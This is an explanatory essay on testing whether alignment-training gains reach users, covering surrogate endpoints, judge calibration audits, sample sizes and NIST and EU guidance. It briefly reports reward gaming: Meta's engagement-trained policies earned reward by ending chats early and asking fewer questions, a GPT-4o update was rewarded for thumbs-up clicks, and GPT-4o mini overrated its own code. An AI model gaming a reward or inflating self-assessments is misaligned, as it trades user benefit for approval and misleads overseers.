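These trials compare different models, or people who use a model with people who don't. None randomly assigns people to two versions of one model that differ only in alignment training. The disappearance of GPT-4o's lead over Llama shows that model scores are a weak guide to users' results. But because the two models differ in size, pretraining data and much else, it doesn't show that the gains from a better reward model or an extra training stage fail to reach users.

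Two experiments described earlier come close to the missing design. Meta randomly assigned users to three versions of a model trained with different weights on a heart reward, but measured their reactions, not whether they accomplished anything. Wen, Zhong and colleagues had people judge answers from before and after RLHF, but the training was faulty, and participants checked finished answers instead of working with the model.

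Alignment training could matter more to users than benchmark scores suggest, because it affects how a model behaves in conversation, where much of the benefit was lost. A stage that taught a model to ask about missing symptoms might help patients without changing its exam score. A stage could also harm patients by making a model ask fewer questions. Meta's heart-trained policies asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

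To test whether the gains from one alignment stage reach users, a developer could give the checkpoints from before and after that stage the same system prompt, interface and response speed. It could then randomly assign people to use one checkpoint, the other, or no model, and score their results on tasks with known answers.

The trial would have to be large. Suppose a stage raises the model's own accuracy by 10 points and a fifth of that gain reaches users, the same share as for the gap among ChatBench users who tried the question first. Users' accuracy might then rise from 43% to 45%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, the trial would need about 9,700 answers for each version, compared with 600 per group in the medical trial. It would need somewhat more if each person answered several questions. At the medical trial's rate of £2.25 for two scenarios, paying participants for both versions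 would cost about £22,000, which is small next to the cost of a training stage like Rufus-Air's SFT.

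## How to test whether an intermediate measure predicts user benefit

A £22,000 trial costs little compared with a training stage, but a developer may try dozens of datasets and settings and can't recruit thousands of people to test each one. Between trials, the developer has to rely on surrogate measures, which are early, inexpensive measurements used in place of the outcome that matters. Reward model accuracy, the score after SFT and a checkpoint's benchmark results are all surrogates. Medical researchers also rely on surrogates, because it can take years to find out whether a drug helps patients live longer, and they have developed ways to check a surrogate before they trust it.

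### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed extra, irregular heartbeats, expecting this to save lives. Between 1986 and 1989, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) compared the drugs with a placebo in more than 1,700 patients at 27 centres. The drugs suppressed the irregular beats but increased deaths, so a doctor who looked only at the heartbeats would have thought the treatment was working.

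In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal definition of a good surrogate, which *Informed decision‐making*, a review of such methods, quotes. A surrogate is valid if testing whether a treatment affects the surrogate is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the true outcome. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint*, a study of a multiple sclerosis drug, turns the definition into four conditions:

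- The treatment improves the true outcome.
- The treatment improves the surrogate.
- The surrogate and the true outcome are correlated.
- After adjustment for the surrogate, the treatment has no significant effect left on the true outcome.

The last condition is the hardest to meet because the surrogate must capture the whole effect of the treatment, which for a language model is a change in training. Once an evaluator knows a response's score, knowing which version of the model wrote it should not help predict whether it benefited the user. Meta's heart-trained policies would probably fail this condition. Some of their hearts came from saying goodbye early, so their responses may be less useful than responses from the original model with the same heart score.

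*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls full capture "a very high, and probably unrealistic standard". *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* points out that a single trial rarely has enough patients to check for full capture. A small trial can also appear to show it by chance, because an imprecisely estimated effect easily loses statistical significance after adjustment for the intermediate measure.

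Each reward model has a single accuracy score, so a trial of two policies, each trained with a different reward model, has only two accuracy values. No statistical adjustment can then separate the effect of accuracy from the effects of everything else that differs between the policies.

Medical statisticians avoid these problems by combining trials. For each trial, they estimate the treatment's effect on the surrogate and on the true outcome, then check how well the first effect predicts the second. This method needs many trials, but a developer could use it to estimate how much users will gain if a change raises the score by a given amount.

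A correlation across individual patients or responses doesn't show that improving the measure will improve outcomes. Easy questions tend to get high-scoring responses, and users who ask them tend to succeed. Scores and success will therefore correlate across responses even if a training change that raises the scores does nothing for users. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains that common causes like this can lead to a "surrogate paradox", in which a treatment improves a surrogate that correlates with good outcomes but harms the patient.

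Two of the experiments on language models have roughly the right form. Frick and colleagues put nine policies on Chatbot Arena, all started from the same model, so each policy's effect on votes can be compared with its reward model's accuracy. The 489 comparisons at Meta each pair a predicted change in engagement with the change measured live. In both experiments, the outcome measured (votes or engagement) is itself a surrogate for user benefit.

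### Calibrating a cheap judge

In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) adapt surrogate methods to language model judges. A cheap judge scores every response, and an expensive one, called the oracle, scores a small sample. They use the sample to fit a function f that predicts the oracle's score Y from the cheap judge's score S. A more elaborate version also accounts for response length, because judges often favour long answers whatever their quality.

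They fit f on the responses of one policy. Before using it for another policy, they recommend an audit, which means collecting expensive scores for about 50 to 200 of that policy's responses and testing whether

average of (Y − f(S)) = 0

If the average error is clearly not zero, the evaluator either refits the function or does not report an absolute score for that policy. The audit is easier to pass than Prentice's last condition because errors can cancel. A judge that overrates answers to beginners and underrates answers to experts could still pass.

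The main experiment used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena and five policies. Three were the same Llama 3.3 70B model, once as the baseline, once with a different random seed and once with a different system prompt. The others were a larger Llama model and a policy designed to give poor, confusing answers.

Averaged over many sample sizes, the raw judge ranked 90.9% of policy pairs correctly, and the calibrated judge with the length adjustment ranked 94.4% correctly. Four of the ten pairs include the deliberately bad policy, which is easy to rank. If both judges always placed it last, the raw judge ranked about 85% of the other six pairs correctly, and the calibrated judge about 91%.

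Calibration made more difference to the error margins. None of the raw judge's 95% intervals contained the true value, while about 95% of the calibrated ones did. With expensive labels for only 5% of the baseline's responses, the calibrated method ranked 99% of pairs correctly for $4.05, against $55 for labelling everything. The $4.05 excludes audits, which would add 50 to 200 labels for each of the other four policies and reduce the saving from fourteenfold to between ninefold and twelvefold.

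The audit passed the three ordinary policies and failed the bad one, which the calibrated judge overrated by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a separate test, it also detected that GPT-4o mini overrated its own code by 0.065. Smaller errors would be harder to detect. If the errors on individual responses have a standard deviation of 0.2, an audit of 100 labels has a margin of error of about ±0.04, and two good candidates may well differ by less than that.

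As a shortcut, Landesberg and Narayan also tried estimating each policy's quality from the baseline's logged responses, giving more weight to those the policy was likely to produce. Depending on the version, this ranked only 37% to 47% of pairs correctly, no better than guessing, partly because the logs contained few responses typical of the other policies. A developer therefore has to generate new responses to judge a substantially different model, rather than rely on old conversations.

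The oracle in the main experiment was GPT-5, so the results show that a cheap model can stand in for an expensive one but provide no evidence about users. Landesberg and Narayan expect human ratings or business outcomes to serve as the oracle in real use, though these cost far more and are noisier. The audit is still worth copying because it gives developers a routine way to detect when a score has stopped matching the outcome.

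### Why the links can't simply be chained

Suppose a developer has never compared reward model accuracy with user benefit directly but has good figures for two links. Accuracy has a correlation of 0.6 with test results, and test results have a correlation of 0.6 with user benefit. It is tempting to multiply the two and expect 0.36 from end to end. But if the links have correlations r₁ and r₂, the correlation between the ends can lie anywhere in the range

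r₁ · r₂ ± √((1 − r₁²) · (1 − r₂²))

Here that is 0.36 ± 0.64, or −0.28 to 1.

The range follows from treating each correlation as the cosine of an angle between two measures. A correlation of 0.6 corresponds to about 53 degrees. If accuracy is 53 degrees from the test results, and the test results are 53 degrees from user benefit, then accuracy and user benefit can be anywhere from 0 to 106 degrees apart, so their correlation can be anywhere from 1 to −0.28. The simple product is right only if accuracy doesn't help predict user benefit once the test results are known, which is close to Prentice's last condition.

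A reward model benchmark can easily have no correlation with user benefit, even when both correlate with the same test score. Suppose the test score is the sum of correctness and charm, which vary independently and by the same amount. If the benchmark measures how well a reward model improves charm, and users benefit only from correctness, then the benchmark and user benefit each have a correlation of 0.71 with the test score but none with each other.

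Longer chains need stronger correlations. In the chain from accuracy to true reward, then test results, then user benefit, each of the three links needs a correlation above 0.87 to guarantee a positive correlation between accuracy and user benefit. That is the worst case, and the true value will often be nearer the middle of the range. However, the formula assumes that all the correlations come from the same set of models. Published figures for different links come from different models, tasks and algorithms, so combining them doesn't guarantee even this range.

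### How many variants and how many votes

The alternative is to measure the end-to-end relationship directly, which takes more data than most published studies have. To get an interval for a correlation r from n models, statisticians usually convert it to

z = ½ · log((1 + r) / (1 − r))

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). For Frick and colleagues' correlation of 0.77 with nine reward models, z is 1.02 and its standard error is 0.41. The 95% interval for z runs from 0.22 to 1.82, and converting back gives correlations from 0.22 to 0.95.

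The n in this formula is the number of reward models. More voters would make each policy's score more precise, but they would not make the nine reward models more representative of reward models in general. With 30 reward models and the same correlation, the interval would run from 0.57 to 0.88.

Votes limit a different question, which is whether one policy beats another. To have an 80% chance of detecting a win rate that differs from 50% by δ, an evaluator needs about

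(1.96 + 0.84)² · 0.25 / δ²

independent votes.

| True win rate | Votes needed |
|---|---|
| 51% | 19,600 |
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 785 |
| 60% | 196 |

Frick and colleagues collected 12,190 votes across all their comparisons, too few to detect an improvement of one or two points between a particular pair of policies. Users might still care about such improvements, particularly if several training changes each contribute one. If each person uses only one version and the evaluator compares success rates, detecting a one-point difference near 50% takes about 39,200 answers per version.

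A language model judge can reduce the number of human votes needed, though usually not by much. The judge scores a very large number of pairs, people vote on a random subset, and the evaluator corrects the judge's average by its average error on that subset. The number of votes needed then falls by the share of the variation in votes that the judge explains. If people split evenly overall and the judge agrees with them on 75% of pairs, its correlation with their votes is 0.5 and it explains a quarter of the variation. The requirement then falls from 19,600 votes to about 14,700.

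### A procedure

A developer with enough resources could test an intermediate measure as follows.

1. Choose the user outcome before training anything, and decide how small an improvement would still be worth having. The outcome should not be something that training rewards, as thumbs-up clicks were in the GPT-4o update. For a customer support assistant, it might be the share of customers whose problem stays solved for a week.

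2. Build many variants of the component, including a few weak ones. Twenty variants give roughly an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.6. Weak variants help to find the score below which training fails, but they can also supply nearly all of the correlation, as they did in the RewardBench 2 experiments. Calculate it with and without them. The other variants should differ in the ways that real candidates differ, such as their training data or starting checkpoint.

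3. Put every variant through the same later stages, and repeat some runs with different random seeds to find out how much of the variation is luck.

4. Test each final model in the exact configuration planned for release, with the same system prompt, filters, tools, numerical precision and response speed. Record an identifier for the whole configuration.

5. Estimate each link and also the direct relationship between the component's score and the user outcome. The direct relationship determines whether the score can replace a user trial, and the links help to find the fault if it can't. Report the slope as well as the correlation, so that a colleague can see how much user benefit to expect from one more point of accuracy.

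6. Use the result to predict the outcomes for new variants, and write the predictions down before testing. This matters most when the team has tried several measures and kept the best one. Frick and colleagues selected their 0.77 in this way, and nobody has yet checked it on a tenth reward model.

7. Repeat the exercise after a change of policy, training algorithm or type of prompt. A reward model that is best for best-of-N can be a poor choice for PPO.

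8. After release, keep a small, randomly chosen group of users on the previous system for a month or more. A one-week test could not have shown the mismatch between conversation length and thirty-day retention on the Chai app. (If the previous system has a serious safety problem, the developer has to fix it for this group too.)

In steps 2 and 3, it is not obvious how to balance the number of variants against the number of runs of each. Suppose the developer can do 24 runs, the true correlation is 0.8, and chance in training causes as much variation between the final models as the real differences between variants do. With 24 variants and one run each, the measured correlation will typically be about 0.57. With eight variants and three runs each, it will typically be about 0.69, because averaging the runs removes some of the noise.

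The correlation of 0.57 is nevertheless the stronger evidence, because with 24 points a correlation above about 0.4 is distinguishable from zero, while with eight points it has to exceed about 0.7. Adding variants is therefore a better way to validate a measure than repeating runs, beyond the repeats needed to estimate the noise. Repeated runs are more useful when a developer has to choose between two candidates.

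The user tests in step 5 are more feasible than the table of votes suggests, because the variants don't each have to beat the baseline by a significant margin. Twenty variants with 785 votes each would take 15,700 votes, about 30% more than Frick and colleagues collected. However, votes measure approval, and a trial that scored people's success at a task would cost more per answer.

### What to keep on a small budget

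A team that can train only two or three variants can still test whether one change helped, but it can't estimate the correlation between its measure and user benefit, and it shouldn't claim to have validated the measure. The test requires an outcome chosen in advance, the exact release configuration, and a blind comparison of the models from before and after the change. About 800 independent judgments are enough to detect a win rate of 55%. If the task has known answers, the team can also check whether people preferred the correct ones.

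Component scores are most useful to such a team for ruling out bad candidates with little compute. Average accuracy doesn't separate the remaining candidates well, so the team should also look at each reward model's accuracy in its weakest domain and the variance of its scores on the policy's own responses. For a checkpoint that will undergo reinforcement learning on checkable problems, pass@k is a better screen than the score after SFT.

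If the team uses a language model judge, it should use its human labels to calibrate and audit that judge. With a fixed number of expensive labels, Landesberg and Narayan got more precise estimates when the cheap judge scored more prompts than when a larger share of a smaller set of prompts was labelled. A few days of hands-on use are also worthwhile, since expert testers gave an early warning about the GPT-4o update.

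A team that already has users can keep a small comparison group on the old system for little more than the cost of running it. If the team could not do both, I would keep this group and drop the separate estimates of each link.

### Testing the whole or the parts

Researchers disagree about how much a developer can learn from testing components. Malik and colleagues want benchmarks that can substitute for full training runs, while Vishwarupe and colleagues reject conclusions based only on tests of the model when those conclusions are about deployed systems.

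End-to-end tests measure user benefit itself, including effects that appear only in combination, as the GPT-4o problem apparently did. But they are slow, need many people and expose some of them to a model that may be worse. A disappointing result also doesn't show which stage was responsible.

If performance drops when several changes are combined, developers can look for the cause by testing different combinations. With five changes, a team could train one model with all five and five more that each leave out one. If performance recovers when a particular change is missing, that change is probably involved. This takes six full training runs instead of one, and the differences between the models may be too small to detect without thousands of answers from each.

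Component tests are fast enough to run after every change, and they can find faults while they are still easy to fix. For some dangers they are the only acceptable method, since no developer should release a model to find out whether it helps people make weapons. But a component score has to be validated against user outcomes before it can be treated as evidence of user benefit, and that validation may not hold after the policy or algorithm changes.

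The disagreement therefore depends largely on how long a validated relationship between the intermediate measure and user benefit lasts. One expensive study can support hundreds of decisions based on the measure if the relationship holds for a year, but the developer will still need regular end-to-end tests if it breaks every few months. There is little evidence on how long such relationships last. Meta's calibrated score still worked on eight later experiments, but the uncalibrated version did not, and the predictions concerned only engagement.

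For now, it makes sense for developers to use component tests to reject candidates, but to require an end-to-end test before accepting one. Very low reward model scores have been associated with poor policies, while high scores have been associated with both good and mediocre ones. This rule will sometimes reject a good candidate, such as the model from Tice and colleagues that behaved worst before post-training and improved afterwards. Developers should therefore set the rejection threshold low enough to exclude only clear failures.

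### What official guidance asks for

A programme at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) comes close to comparing tests with use. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes its pilot, in which NIST tested seven applications from five organisations at three levels. Model testing uses a fixed set of prompts. In red teaming, people try to break the application's rules, and in field testing, they use it as they normally might. According to NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024), the programme follows the same tasks across all three levels.

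The table shows example results from NIST (2025) for three applications, based on labels that trained annotators gave the conversations. Scores run from 0 to 10, and higher scores mean a greater risk that the application's output is invalid or unreliable. NIST warns against comparing the applications because each had a different task.

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
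|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 3.52 | 3.06 |
| TV guide that must avoid spoilers | 2.29 | 3.75 | 3.58 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.74 | 3.56 |

The fixed prompts made the travel planner look much safer than it did in the field test and the meal planner look much riskier. But there were only five fixed prompts for travel and eight for meals, and one of the meal prompts asked for hamburgers and hot dogs "the more raw, the better". The differences may reflect those few prompts more than model testing in general.

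Even the field test did not measure user benefit. Its questionnaire asked people whether they had planned a meal quickly and how likely they were to cook it, so it recorded their opinions and intentions. Users also saw less risk in the meal planner than annotators did (2.03 versus 3.56). NIST evaluated finished applications without comparing them to earlier training checkpoints, so the pilot can't show whether gains at one stage persist. However, a developer could use the pilot's three-level design to test two checkpoints.

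The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for complying with the AI Act, covers the most advanced general-purpose AI models. Companies that sign it agree to run light evaluations at suitable points during development and to complete a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market. Evaluations in the full assessment must be reproducible and have internal and external validity, meaning that the results are sound and hold outside the test. They must also match how people are expected to use the model, including its tools and supporting software.

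The light evaluations don't have to meet these standards, and the rules for evaluations don't require companies to show that early results predict later ones. After release, companies must monitor the model, including inside their own products, and the chapter gives user feedback as one possible method. All of these duties concern large-scale risks such as weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, so a company could meet them without measuring whether its latest alignment training made the model more useful to users.
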